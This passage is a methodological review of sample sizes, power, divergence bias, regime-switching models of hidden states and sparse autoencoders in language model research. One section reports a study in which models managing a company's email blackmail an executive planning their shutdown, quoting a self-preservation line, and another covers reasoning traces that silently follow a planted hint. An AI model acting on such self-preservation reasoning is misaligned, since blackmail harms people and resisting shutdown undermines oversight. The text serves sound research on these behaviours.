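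The new prompts need to be more than variants of the old ones, though. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small maths model on problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, it was 9.2 points, because about three quarters of the variance lay between templates. Going from five to ten problems per template would reduce the standard deviation by only about 2%. If the ten-generation study added 90 prompts by rewording its original ten, it would gain far less than the table suggests.

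### When a second generation is worth it

Prompts are rarely free, since someone has to write and check them. Let a prompt cost *c*_p and a generation *c*_g, so that a budget *B* pays for *B*/(*c*_p + *Rc*_g) prompts. Substituting this for *P* gives a variance of

(σ_b² + σ_w²/*R*)(*c*_p + *Rc*_g)/*B*.

Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with *R*, σ_b²*Rc*_g, and one that shrinks, σ_w²*c*_p/*R*. The total is smallest where the two are equal:

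*R*\* = √(σ_w²*c*_p / σ_b²*c*_g).

In the example above, a prompt that costs nine times as much as a generation justifies four generations.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, use this formula and estimate its inputs for 16 models. Each model attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompt templates. Averaged over the models, about 80% of problems had the same result in all five attempts. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most. By the formula, the optimal number of attempts per problem rises above one when adding a problem takes as many resources as about 3.5 generations. Because attempts come in whole numbers, a second one is worthwhile only above about seven generations.

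These figures come from a temperature of 0.3, at which models seldom pick unlikely tokens. Higher temperatures would probably increase the variance within prompts. The share of variance within prompts also depends on the outcome being measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports on 12 models that answered ten creativity prompts 100 times each. For the originality of the answers, differences between prompts explained 36% of the variance and repeated sampling from the same model explained 11%. For fluency, prompts explained 4% and repeated sampling 34%, so a researcher studying something like fluency has much more reason to sample each prompt repeatedly.

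There are two other reasons to sample a prompt more than once. One is that the claim may be about those particular prompts. The between-prompt term then disappears, and the variance is σ_w²/(*P* × *R*). Zhou and colleagues show that an interval that treated all of a model's attempts as independent was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for a claim about the same 99 problems.

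The other reason is that one generation per prompt cannot separate the two variances. Two are enough, because two generations from the same prompt disagree with an average probability of 2σ_w². In the example, 32% of pairs would disagree. The ten-generation study has no such pairs. With 100 generations in total, sampling 50 prompts twice gives a standard error of 5.8 points, only slightly more than the 5.0 points from sampling 100 prompts once.

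Wording also adds variance, since a researcher could have phrased each request differently. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items, wordings and repeated runs as separate random draws, so the variance from each averages out only with more draws of the same kind. More draws within a design do not average out the effects of model, temperature and scoring method, so researchers have to vary these deliberately and report how the result changes.

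### Comparing conditions on the same prompts

As with comparisons within a generation, using the same prompts in both conditions makes a comparison more precise. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this, sampling eight responses from every model to each of 200 prompts. The analysis has to group responses by prompt, or the added precision is lost.

The number of prompts needed now depends on how much the effect varies between prompts. Suppose an intervention raises the rate by ten points on average, the effect has a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts, and σ_w² is 0.16 in both conditions. The variance of the estimated effect is (0.15² + 2 × 0.16/*R*)/*P*. For 80% power, researchers would need about 270 prompts with one generation per condition, 43 prompts with ten, or 23 prompts with 50. The total number of generations rises from 540 to 860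 to 2,300. If writing prompts is slow and generating text takes little compute, ten generations per condition may be the best choice.

### What greedy decoding leaves unmeasured

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives essentially one generation per prompt. This makes σ_w² zero by construction, so by the formulas above, repeating a prompt is pointless for a claim about greedy output.

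If people use the model with sampling, results from greedy decoding can be misleading no matter how many prompts a study includes. For example, if the model enters the "checking" state in 40% of sampled generations on every prompt but never in the greedy generation, a greedy study would find no checking in ten prompts or in 10,000. Adding prompts would only narrow its confidence interval around zero. A study can use greedy decoding for its main recordings and sample several generations for a subset of the prompts to check how typical those recordings are.

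### Resampling from the middle of a text

Generations can also start partway through a text rather than from the prompt. These rollouts hold everything before the starting point fixed, so they can measure the effect of a particular sentence. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) did this for 20 reasoning traces on ten maths problems. For each sentence, it compared the final answers in 100 rollouts that kept the sentence with those in 100 rollouts that started just before it. Traces averaged 144 sentences, so the average trace required about 14,000 rollouts. Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the answers more than those that carried out calculations.

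*Thought Branches*, by Macar and colleagues, applies the method to decisions and allocates rollouts differently depending on the question. In its best-known experiment, a model manages a company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. For each of four models, the team collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 rollouts per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

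Deleting a sentence is not enough to test its effect, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. The team therefore measured resilience by resampling from the sentence and searching the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match was close enough, they resampled again from there. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", survived about one to four rounds, the fewest of any category. The team then compared outcomes when the sentence was present with outcomes when its content appeared nowhere in the remaining text. Removing self-preservation statements had very little effect, while removing plans had more.

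This is strong evidence about individual sentences in one scenario. Two sets of 100 rollouts have 80% power to detect a shift from 50% to about 69%, so they cannot reliably detect small effects of a single sentence, but averages over many sentences are more precise. Because the experiment uses only one prompt, another thousand rollouts per sentence would not show whether self-preservation matters in a different scenario. Macar and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments focus on specific prompts.

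In a second experiment, the team spread the rollouts over 40 multiple-choice questions. The model answered each question 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without. The team kept questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's share by at least ten percentage points, and chose one trace per question that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then pasted each trace into a prompt with no hint, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations at each step. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible. The 40 questions were enough to show that this pattern was common among such traces, but not how common it is among all hinted questions, because the team selected both the questions and the traces.

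The third design reverses the allocation. For the hiring decisions, the team generated 500 base traces for each combination of résumé and candidate name, and resampled once from each sentence in each trace. One rollout gives almost no information about a sentence's effect in a particular trace, so the team grouped similar sentences from different traces into 32 clusters per résumé and averaged the change in the rate of "yes" within each cluster. This estimates how a type of sentence usually affects the decision across the many ways the model might reason about a résumé.

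Even so, the smaller estimates are noisy. With four names, each résumé had 2,000 traces. Even if a cluster appeared once in every trace, the standard error of its effect could be as much as 1.6 points. The cluster "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the five most favourable for four of the eight résumés, with effects of 1.0 to 1.3 points, although the paper describes remarks about overqualification as strongly discouraging. Effects that small could easily be chance. The evidence is stronger for reminders that the question is only whether to interview the candidate. That cluster is among the five most favourable for all eight résumés, with an effect of up to 7.5 points.

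### Why few rollouts exaggerate a divergence

With a yes-or-no decision, the effect of a sentence is a difference between two rates, and sampling errors in either direction cancel on average. With six outcomes, Macar and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*:

*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ log(*P*ᵢ/*Q*ᵢ).

The divergence between two distributions is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Two samples from the same distribution nearly always differ a little, so the estimated divergence is positive even when the true one is zero.

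The size of this bias is easy to derive for large samples. Let both samples come from a distribution with probabilities *p*ᵢ over *K* categories, and let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the two observed shares of category *i*. For small differences, the divergence is about ½ Σ *d*ᵢ²/*p*ᵢ. With sample sizes *n* and *m*, the average of *d*ᵢ² is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)(1/*n* + 1/*m*). One factor of *p*ᵢ cancels, and the remaining terms 1 − *p*ᵢ add up to *K* − 1, which leaves

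(*K* − 1)/2 × (1/*n* + 1/*m*).

*Two-dimensional Parallel Tempering for Constrained Optimization* (2025) derives the part of the bias that comes from estimating *P*, and *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) derives the part that comes from estimating *Q*. With six categories and 100 rollouts each for *P* and *Q*, the bias is 0.05. With ten rollouts each, it would be about 0.5, though the approximation is poor for samples that small.

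The formula does not describe every estimate. If an outcome appears in the first sample but not the second, the estimated divergence is infinite. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, avoid this by adding a small constant to each count in the second sample, which changes the bias and can partly cancel it.

Macar and colleagues report divergences between 0.001 and 0.003 for self-preservation, far below 0.05. They don't explain, in the paper or its appendix, how they estimated these divergences or whether they smoothed or corrected them. Perhaps nearly all rollouts fell into one category, or smoothing made the distributions more similar. Either way, it would be wrong to subtract 0.05 from the published figures.

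The bias may matter more for the comparison between categories. Only rollouts in which an idea never returned count towards its score, and plans returned more often than self-preservation. Plans may therefore have had fewer usable rollouts and a larger upward bias. If *n* fell from 100 to 10 while *m* stayed at 100, the formula would give 0.275 instead of 0.05. This could explain part of the gap between plans and self-preservation. Separate evidence supports the low importance of self-preservation. Inserting self-preservation sentences into traces barely changed the rate of blackmail, and a rate does not have this bias.

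Researchers can measure the bias in their own data by pooling the two sets of rollouts, splitting them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computing the divergence with the same smoothing. They repeat this a thousand times. If the effect is real, the divergence between the original sets should exceed nearly all of those values.

Other measures of distance have the same problem. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) sample 16 continuations at each checkpoint to track how a model's likely answers shift as it reasons. They measure movement by total variation, which for two answers is the change in either answer's share between successive checkpoints. If the model were evenly split between two answers and nothing changed, two sets of 16 continuations would still differ by 14 percentage points on average. When one answer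 is nearly certain, this noise almost vanishes. In the paper's results, the most accurate combinations of model and task show fewer candidate answers and less movement between them, but sampling noise alone would produce some of that association. Another 16 continuations per checkpoint would reduce the noise by about 30%.

### Simulating a study before running it

Formulas can calculate power for simple designs. For other designs, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation. The researcher generates fake data with an assumed effect, runs the planned test on it, and repeats this thousands of times. Power is the share of runs in which the test is significant and the effect has the right sign. In the paper's example, 65% of people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A survey of 100 people would detect this more than 80% of the time,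 and a survey of 25 only about 30%.

For a study of generations, each run of the simulation would draw a rate and an effect for every prompt, sample the generations, and analyse them with the prompt as the unit. The simulation can include unequal numbers of rollouts or a divergence with smoothing, which no simple formula handles.

Simulation also shows where the normal approximation fails. Distinguishing a rate of 50% from one of 100% with 80% power takes 12 generations per condition under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, rather than the eight given by the earlier formula. With eight, the count in the 50% condition can take only nine values, and the test is significant only if that count is three or lower, which happens 36% of the time.

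Choosing the assumptions is the hard part. A pilot can supply the variances if it has enough prompts. In Qiu's maths experiment, pilots with six source questions gave predictions that were off by −38% to +20%, while those with 15 or more stayed between −12% and +16%. Earlier results on similar prompts can replace a new pilot. Card and colleagues advise calculating power for a range of plausible effects. They warn against calculating it afterwards from the observed effect, because significant effects in small studies tend to be exaggerated.

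Software makes most of this routine. SciPy, a standard Python library, computes Wilson and exact intervals, and Bowyer and colleagues provide a small library for Bayesian ones. Card and colleagues published notebooks with their simulations. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) presents sk-power, a newer open-source library for simulating evaluations and estimating the smallest effects they could detect. None of these tools can identify which prompts resemble each other, so the researcher still has to specify the independent unit.

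## Inferring discrete internal states from generation trajectories

The ten-generation study clustered its hidden states without using their order, so each cluster is a region that trajectories pass through. The method doesn't require the model to stay in that region or behave differently there. A stronger claim is that the model is always in one of a few regimes, and the current regime governs how its hidden state moves next. Researchers usually test this claim with a switching linear dynamical system.

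### Building and fitting the model

The researchers first split each generation into sentences and keep one hidden state per sentence, usually from its last token. A text of 25 sentences gives 25 vectors and 24 steps between them. They then reduce each vector to *d* dimensions, a much smaller number. Carson and Reisizadeh use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Harrasse and colleagues train a small network called CEBRA, which places neighbouring sentences from the same text close together and other sentences far apart.

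Each step belongs to one of *K* regimes. The regimes form a Markov chain, which means that the probability of moving from regime *i* to regime *j*, written *T*ᵢⱼ, depends only on the current regime. The probability of staying put, *T*ᵢᵢ, is the regime's persistence. If it is 0.8, an average stay lasts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 steps. Within a regime *s*, the compressed hidden state *z* follows a linear rule:

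*z*ₜ₊₁ = *A*ₛ*z*ₜ + *b*ₛ + noise.

Every regime has its own matrix *A*ₛ, its own offset *b*ₛ and its own noise covariance.

Researchers can't observe the regimes directly, so they fit the system by expectation-maximization. The algorithm starts from a rough guess at the rules and calculates the probability of each regime at each step, given the whole trajectory. It then refits each regime's rule by linear regression, weighting every step by the probability that it belongs to that regime, and re-estimates *T* from the expected number of switches. It repeats these two stages until the estimates barely change. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the final estimates depend on the starting guess.

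To choose *K*, researchers fit the system with one regime, two, three and so on. More regimes nearly always fit better, so they pick the *K* with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2 log *L* + *p* log *n*,

where *L* is the likelihood of the data under the fitted system, *p* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of observations. The second term penalizes complexity. With *d* = 40, a regime has 1,600 numbers in its matrix, 40 in its offset and 820 in its noise covariance. Four regimes, plus 12 free transition probabilities, make 9,852 parameters.

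### Four regimes from short trajectories

Carson and Reisizadeh collected about 9,800 generations from eight models, with roughly 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps in total. They kept 40 dimensions of the hidden states, which hold about half of the variance, and used four regimes. On held-out trajectories, the system predicted the next hidden state with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for a single linear rule that used the uncompressed hidden states. When both used 40 dimensions, R² was 0.74 with four regimes and 0.58 with one.

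The sample is large enough to estimate the rules, since each regime has about 10,000 steps on average. The gain in R² is good evidence that one linear rule is too simple, but much weaker evidence that regimes persist, because the average trajectory has only about four steps and so three chances to switch. If the probability of staying in the same regime at each step were 0.8, 51% of such trajectories would never switch, and the average stay in a regime would be longer than the average trajectory. A trajectory that never switches might be in a persistent regime, or it might differ from the others throughout because of its prompt or the model that generated it. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded steps below a minimum size, so the sequences have gaps.

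Differences between the eight models are a serious alternative explanation for the regimes. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on a set of maths problems had an R² of 0.73 for that model, but only 0.48 for Mistral-7B on the same problems. If each model followed its own single rule, the pooled data would contain eight rules, and the algorithm could report several regimes even though no individual model switched between them.

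Grouping the single rule's errors to choose four regimes also ignored the order of the steps. *Learning diffusion coefficients, kinetic parameters, and the number of underlying states* (2022), a study of moving particles, compared fits that used the order of the observations with fits that did not, on simulated tracks. BIC selected the true number of states in 83% of cases with the order and 72.5% without it.

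Carson and Reisizadeh's second dataset is better suited to measuring persistence. It has about 3,000 trajectories from two models, each around 50 sentences long. The researchers inserted misinformation into some of the prompts and fitted three regimes, which they interpret as factual, transitional and misinformed. However, the insertions were meant to push the model from one regime to another, so some of the switching reflects changes in the input.

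### Why BIC can find states that are not there

BIC assumes that one of the candidate systems is the true one. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) tested BIC when the fitted model was incomplete. A hidden Markov model is related to the switching system but simpler, because each state has a fixed distribution of observations instead of a linear rule. The test data came from systems with two states and one of seven complications that the fitted model left out, such as outliers, gradual change over time or differences between individuals. In every scenario, BIC mostly chose more than two states, because extra states "mop up" the structure that the model leaves out.

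Hidden-state models can also find several regimes where there is only one. If the true rule is slightly nonlinear, several linear rules, each covering a different region, will approximate it better than one. If step sizes vary a lot, the algorithm can fit a "calm" regime and a "jumpy" one, even if every step size is drawn independently from the same distribution. Carson and Reisizadeh argue for regimes partly because neither a normal nor a Laplace distribution fits the errors of their single rule, but this excludes only those two distributions.

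More data makes the problem worse. In 40 dimensions, going from one regime to two adds 2,462 parameters. With 40,000 steps, the second regime lowers BIC if it raises the log-likelihood by more than

½ × 2,462 × log(40,000) ≈ 13,000,

or 0.33 per step. With 400,000 steps, the threshold is only 0.04 per step. The benefit of a slightly better approximation grows in proportion to the data, while the penalty grows only with its logarithm. If the true process is not in the list of candidates, a large enough sample will therefore justify another regime almost regardless of how small the improvement is.

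Other criteria do not solve this. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a weaker penalty and, according to *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models* (2018), can select an overly complex model no matter how much data there is. In *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models*, Dupont, Marcoux and colleagues (2024) add separate penalties for two kinds of surplus state: those the system almost never visits and near-duplicates of another state. In their simulations, this method found the right number of states more often than AIC or BIC when the model was misspecified. They designed it for tracking animals such as narwhals, and it would need adapting to a system with a matrix for every regime.

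BIC can also underestimate the number of states. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) simulated 10,731 observations, the length of a real series of edits, from a system with eight states. BIC usually gave a number well below eight. Whether BIC gives too many states or too few depends on the data, so researchers have to measure the error for their own case.

### Do reasoning models have more regimes?

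For their four pairs of base and reasoning models, Harrasse and colleagues used three maths benchmarks (7,473 problems from GSM8K, 500 from MATH-500 and 800 from SVAMP) and 4,000 problems from MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects. The table gives averages over the benchmarks. The effective number of states depends on how evenly the model uses its regimes, so four equally common regimes count as four, and a rare regime adds little. The transition score measures how far the probabilities of moving to each regime are from being equal.

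| Model pair (base → reasoning) | Effective states | Persistence | Transition score | Persistence − 1/states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.39 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.43 → 0.58 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

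The transition score is the only measure that rose clearly in all four pairs, and Harrasse and colleagues call it their most consistent evidence. But it adds almost no information to the other two measures. If the chance of staying in the same regime is *p* and no other regime has a chance above 1/*K*, the score is exactly *p* − 1/*K*. The last column shows this value, calculated from the first two measures, and it is never more than 0.02 from the reported score. In the two smaller Qwen pairs, the score rose because BIC selected more regimes, and in Llama-8B it rose because the regimes persisted longer.

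The number of states is less consistent than the averages suggest. For Llama-8B, it rose on MATH-500 but fell on the other three benchmarks. For Qwen-14B, it was 3.0 for both models on MATH-500. Repeated runs with different seeds changed the count by about one state in several settings. The table's figures for the three smaller pairs come from the final layer, although the appendix recommends a middle layer because final-layer vectors tend to collapse into a few modes of token prediction. The choice of layer does not seem to matter much, since Qwen-14B still goes from 3.3 to 5.7 states when averaged over both layers and five seeds, with persistence almost unchanged.

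Persistence is hard to compare between systems with different numbers of regimes. Harrasse and colleagues prove that one can split a regime into identical copies without changing the distribution of the data, but switches between the copies lower the measured persistence. Suppose a regime accounts for a quarter of all steps and has a persistence of 0.8. Splitting it into two copies that alternate at random lowers the overall persistence by 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.10, about as much as the largest difference in the table.

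Using the same *K* for both models avoids much of this problem. With five regimes throughout, the reasoning model had higher persistence in all 12 combinations of the three smaller pairs and four benchmarks. For Qwen-14B, the exception in the main table, persistence rose from 0.74 to 0.82 on GSM8K and from 0.54 to 0.84 on SVAMP. This comparison is better evidence for greater persistence than the main table. However, when Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-8B themselves on 100,000 reasoning traces, its persistence fell.

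### What the checks rule out

One check shuffled the sentences within each text before fitting the switching system. For the Qwen-14B reasoning model on GSM8K, the average unbroken stay in a regime fell from 8.0 steps to 3.0. In all the settings reported in detail, the system went from predicting better than a single linear rule to predicting worse. Sentence order therefore matters, but it also matters in a trajectory that drifts smoothly without regimes, so such a trajectory could produce the same result.

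If five equally common regimes occurred in random order, the average stay would be 1.25 steps, but the shuffled texts from the Llama-8B base model gave an average of 4.55. Either one regime dominated, or sentences from the same text tended to get the same label whatever their order. A constant difference between texts can therefore look like persistence over time.

Reasoning models also solve more problems, so Harrasse and colleagues repeated the analysis on problems that both models in a pair had solved. Only GSM8K had enough of these problems: 1,065 for Qwen-1.5B and 1,116 for Qwen-14B. The average stay still rose from 2.2 to 4.7 steps for Qwen-1.5B and from 2.9 to 8.7 for Qwen-14B, so correctness cannot explain the whole difference.

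CEBRA's training places neighbouring sentences close together, which might create persistence. When the researchers trained it on randomly chosen pairs from the same text instead, reasoning models kept their higher persistence in all 12 settings. But persistence for the Qwen-14B base model on GSM8K fell from 0.74 to 0.50, so the encoder had produced a good part of it.

They also tested whether the regimes form a Markov chain. If they do, squaring the matrix of one-step transition probabilities should give the two-step probabilities. The match was closer for reasoning models than for scrambled sequences. But the algorithm that assigns the labels already assumes a Markov chain, which makes the test easier to pass.

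Perhaps the most useful check compared the regimes with the text, using another language model to label each sentence by its role in the solution. In the Qwen-1.5B reasoning model, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of the self-checks. The regimes evidently track something about the content, but this doesn't show that the content changes in discrete jumps, since pieces of a continuous path would also differ in content.

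### Tests of the fitted system and interventions on the network

Harrasse and colleagues describe two experiments as causal, but only one changes the language model. In the state-swap test, they shuffled which fitted rule went with which regime and measured how well the rules predicted the next hidden state. Prediction got much worse for every model and benchmark.

This would happen even without real regimes, because the algorithm labels each step using the whole trajectory, including the hidden state that the rule is supposed to predict. Suppose a single linear rule makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 1, and an algorithm assigns the positive errors to one regime and the negative errors to another. The average errors of the two groups are +0.80 and −0.80, and correcting for them reduces the mean squared error to 0.36. Swapping the two labels raises it to 2.91, so the test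 would find two regimes in data that have one. Carson and Reisizadeh's R² may have a similar problem. Their formula uses only hidden states up to the current step, but the algorithm they cite for computing it also uses later ones.

The transplant experiment does intervene on the network. While a base model generated text, the researchers took its hidden state every 20 tokens, found the nearest regime of the reasoning model, and pushed the hidden state towards the regime most likely to come next. They used problems the base model had failed in all eight attempts. With steering, the base model solved between 22% and 60% of these problems at least once in eight new attempts, across six combinations of model and benchmark with 27 to 50 problems each.

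The comparison score without steering is zero only because the researchers selected problems that the model had failed without it. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has a 43% chance of failing eight times in a row, and then a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight new attempts. For a problem it solves 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in the new attempts is 34%. Luck alone could therefore produce results in the reported range. A convincing version would include eight new attempts without steering and eight with steering of the same size in random directions.

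Harrasse and colleagues also used the regimes to decide which partly written solutions to abandon. This beat a majority vote over several answers in 11 of 12 settings, by 4.5 percentage points on average over all 12. Their selection rule combines the regimes with other scores, so it is unclear how much the regimes contributed.

### Longer texts and larger samples

None of these checks held text length fixed, and reasoning models usually write more. Suppose every text has an opening, a middle and an end, with exactly two switches between regimes. A text of seven sentences has six steps, four of which stay in the same regime, so its persistence is 0.67. A text of 41 sentences has a persistence of 38/40, or 0.95. Longer texts also give BIC more data, which can increase the number of regimes it selects. To control for length, researchers can cut the longer texts to the length of the shorter ones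 and use equal numbers of sentences from both models, although the cut texts will lack an ending.

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* that the effect of length can be large enough to reverse a conclusion. They measured how direct a trajectory is by dividing the distance between its first and last hidden states by the length of the path. In a random walk, the path length grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the distance grows with the square root of that number, so four times as many steps halve the directness. On programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness in six reasoning models was −0.73 before adjusting for length and +0.41 after.

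The study covers 500 problems in each of three domains, with five generations per problem, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal. The form of the adjustment is a bigger concern, because two similar formulas gave almost identical model rankings while two others gave quite different ones. The gap between reasoning models and their baselines on programming problems appeared under all four formulas, but its size varied.

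*The Geometry of Thought* illustrates how sample size can affect such measures. It takes one hidden state from the end of each prompt and counts the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance. Code needed the fewest, 92 to 115, which the paper interprets as a compact structure. But there were only 164 code prompts, and 164 points cannot span more than 163 dimensions. Science, with 500 prompts, needed about 236 components, and maths, with 7,473, needed 501. A fair comparison would use the same number of prompts from each domain. The paper's "discrete strategic modes" in code are clusters of the same 164 vectors, which were taken before the model had written anything, so they are groups of prompts.

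The paper also reports that successive steps between tokens point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.4 in every domain. It compares this with zero, the value for a random walk, and suggests that the zigzag comes from the transformer's architecture. But independent points scattered around a centre would give an expected value of about −0.5, because a step towards an unusual point is typically followed by a step back. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring points would raise this to −0.4.

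### A recovery test

Researchers can find out how their own analysis behaves by running it on simulated data with a known number of regimes. They start with one:

1. Fit a single linear rule to the real trajectories and keep its errors.
2. Use the rule to simulate the same number of trajectories with the same lengths. For the noise, draw whole error vectors at random from the real ones, which preserves their unusual shape.
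3. Run the full analysis and record how many regimes BIC selects, how persistent they are, and how much they improve prediction.
4. Repeat this 100 times.

If the encoder is trained, as CEBRA is, the simulation has to produce uncompressed vectors so that researchers can retrain the encoder each time.

If the simulated datasets usually yield four regimes, finding four in the real data is little evidence that the regimes exist. If none of the 100 does, the p-value is about 0.01. An intermediate result is likely when the real errors form clusters, because the random draws preserve the clusters but remove their order. BIC may then select several regimes in the simulated data too, so the researchers should compare persistence and held-out prediction instead. They should also simulate other systems without regimes, such as a curved rule or one that changes gradually over the text, because each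 simulation can rule out only the system it simulates.

In the second half of the test, the researchers simulate data from the fitted four-regime system, with 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories. For each size, they refit the system many times and record how often BIC selects four regimes and what share of steps get the right label. The smallest size that succeeds in, say, 90% of runs is the minimum sample for regimes as distinct as these. Real data will probably require more trajectories, because the simulated data satisfy every assumption of the fitted system.

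Carson and Reisizadeh simulated trajectories from their four-regime system, and these resembled the real ones in step size, autocorrelation and the share of time in each regime. But they did not report how well a one-regime system would have matched the real trajectories, or whether a new fit would recover the four regimes. Gjølbye and colleagues have published trajectories for 7,500 generations from each of 11 models, so researchers can try such tests without recording their own.

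### Restarts, split halves and rare regimes

Because expectation-maximization can stop at a poor solution, researchers should run it from at least 20 random starting points and keep the best fit. They should also compare its labels with those from the other good fits. If several starts reach nearly the same likelihood with different labels, the data do not support any one division into regimes over the others.

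Researchers can also split the prompts into two halves, fit a system to each, and apply both systems to a third set of generations. Regime numbering is arbitrary, so they first match the labels in whichever way gives the best agreement. Poor agreement means the regimes are unstable, but good agreement is less conclusive because a clustering algorithm will divide two large samples from one elongated cloud of points in nearly the same places. Running the same check on the one-regime simulations gives a baseline.

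Some measures of agreement are high almost automatically. Harrasse and colleagues fitted four regimes to each of four benchmarks and found that the transition matrices for three of the benchmarks had a similarity of at least 0.85 to one another. By the same formula, two systems that each stay in their current regime 80% of the time would have a similarity of 0.80, even if they never switched from a given regime to the same new one.

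Detecting rare regimes requires many generations. If a regime appears in 10% of generations, it takes about 155 generations to have a 95% chance of seeing it in at least ten. A regime that appears in only one or two texts may just reflect their topic, even if it covers many tokens.

### Regimes in the ten-generation study

If the researchers in the ten-generation study used k-means and set the number of clusters to four, the algorithm would have returned four whatever the data looked like. A good first check would be to count how many of each cluster's tokens come from each generation. If most of a cluster's tokens come from two or three generations, the cluster probably represents their subject matter.

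A researcher fitting a switching system instead would have about 250 sentences and 240 steps. In 40 dimensions, that gives 9,600 numbers to estimate 9,852 parameters. Each regime would have about 60 steps, and fitting its rule uses up 41 of them in every dimension. That leaves about 19, which is too few to estimate a 40-by-40 noise covariance. The likelihood can then grow without limit, so BIC is meaningless.

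A three-dimensional system has only 84 parameters and can be fitted, but reducing the data to three dimensions would probably discard most of the variance. Using tokens instead of sentences gives 4,990 steps, but the likelihood would count each one as new evidence even though they all come from the same ten texts. Splitting the study in half would leave five generations in each half.

A rough calculation gives a more sensible sample size for a first attempt. In ten dimensions, each rule has 11 coefficients per dimension. A common rule of thumb is ten observations per coefficient, which means 110 steps in each regime. If the rarest regime accounts for 5% of steps, the study needs 2,200 steps in total. At 24 steps per generation, that is about 92 generations, preferably each from a different prompt. The recovery test can then show whether 92 is enough.

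## How many tokens and training runs sparse features need

Clustering gives each hidden state a single label, but a hidden state probably carries several pieces of information, such as the topic of the text and the grammar of the current sentence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that breaks hidden states down into simpler features. The number of tokens limits how well the SAE can learn each feature, and the number of training runs limits how well researchers can tell which features would turn up again in another run.

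### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns a hidden state *h* of *d* numbers into *F* activations, one for each feature, where *F* is usually much larger than *d*:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc).

The function σ sets most of the activations to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state from the few that remain:

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. Researchers start from random weights and adjust them over millions of tokens to reduce the squared error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². The older ReLU design sets negative activations to zero and penalizes the size of the rest. A TopK SAE keeps only the *k* largest activations for each token. With *k* = 64 and 16,384 features, the average feature is active on one token in 256.

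Researchers find out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. When there are thousands of features, researchers usually ask a language model to write an explanation of each one, then score the explanation by how well it predicts where the feature is active in new text.

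### Matching features between runs

SAE features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers match them by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The usual threshold is 0.7. Among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the best match for a given direction would reach only about 0.14, so a match at 0.7 is very unlikely to be chance. It is still a loose match, because 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and two features that both match a third can therefore be at right angles to each other.

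Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. They paired features one to one, once by encoder and once by decoder, and counted a feature as shared if both methods gave the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. In SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For a smaller model, Pythia-160M, the figure was 42%. Even with nine runs on that model, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the hidden states but does not give a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

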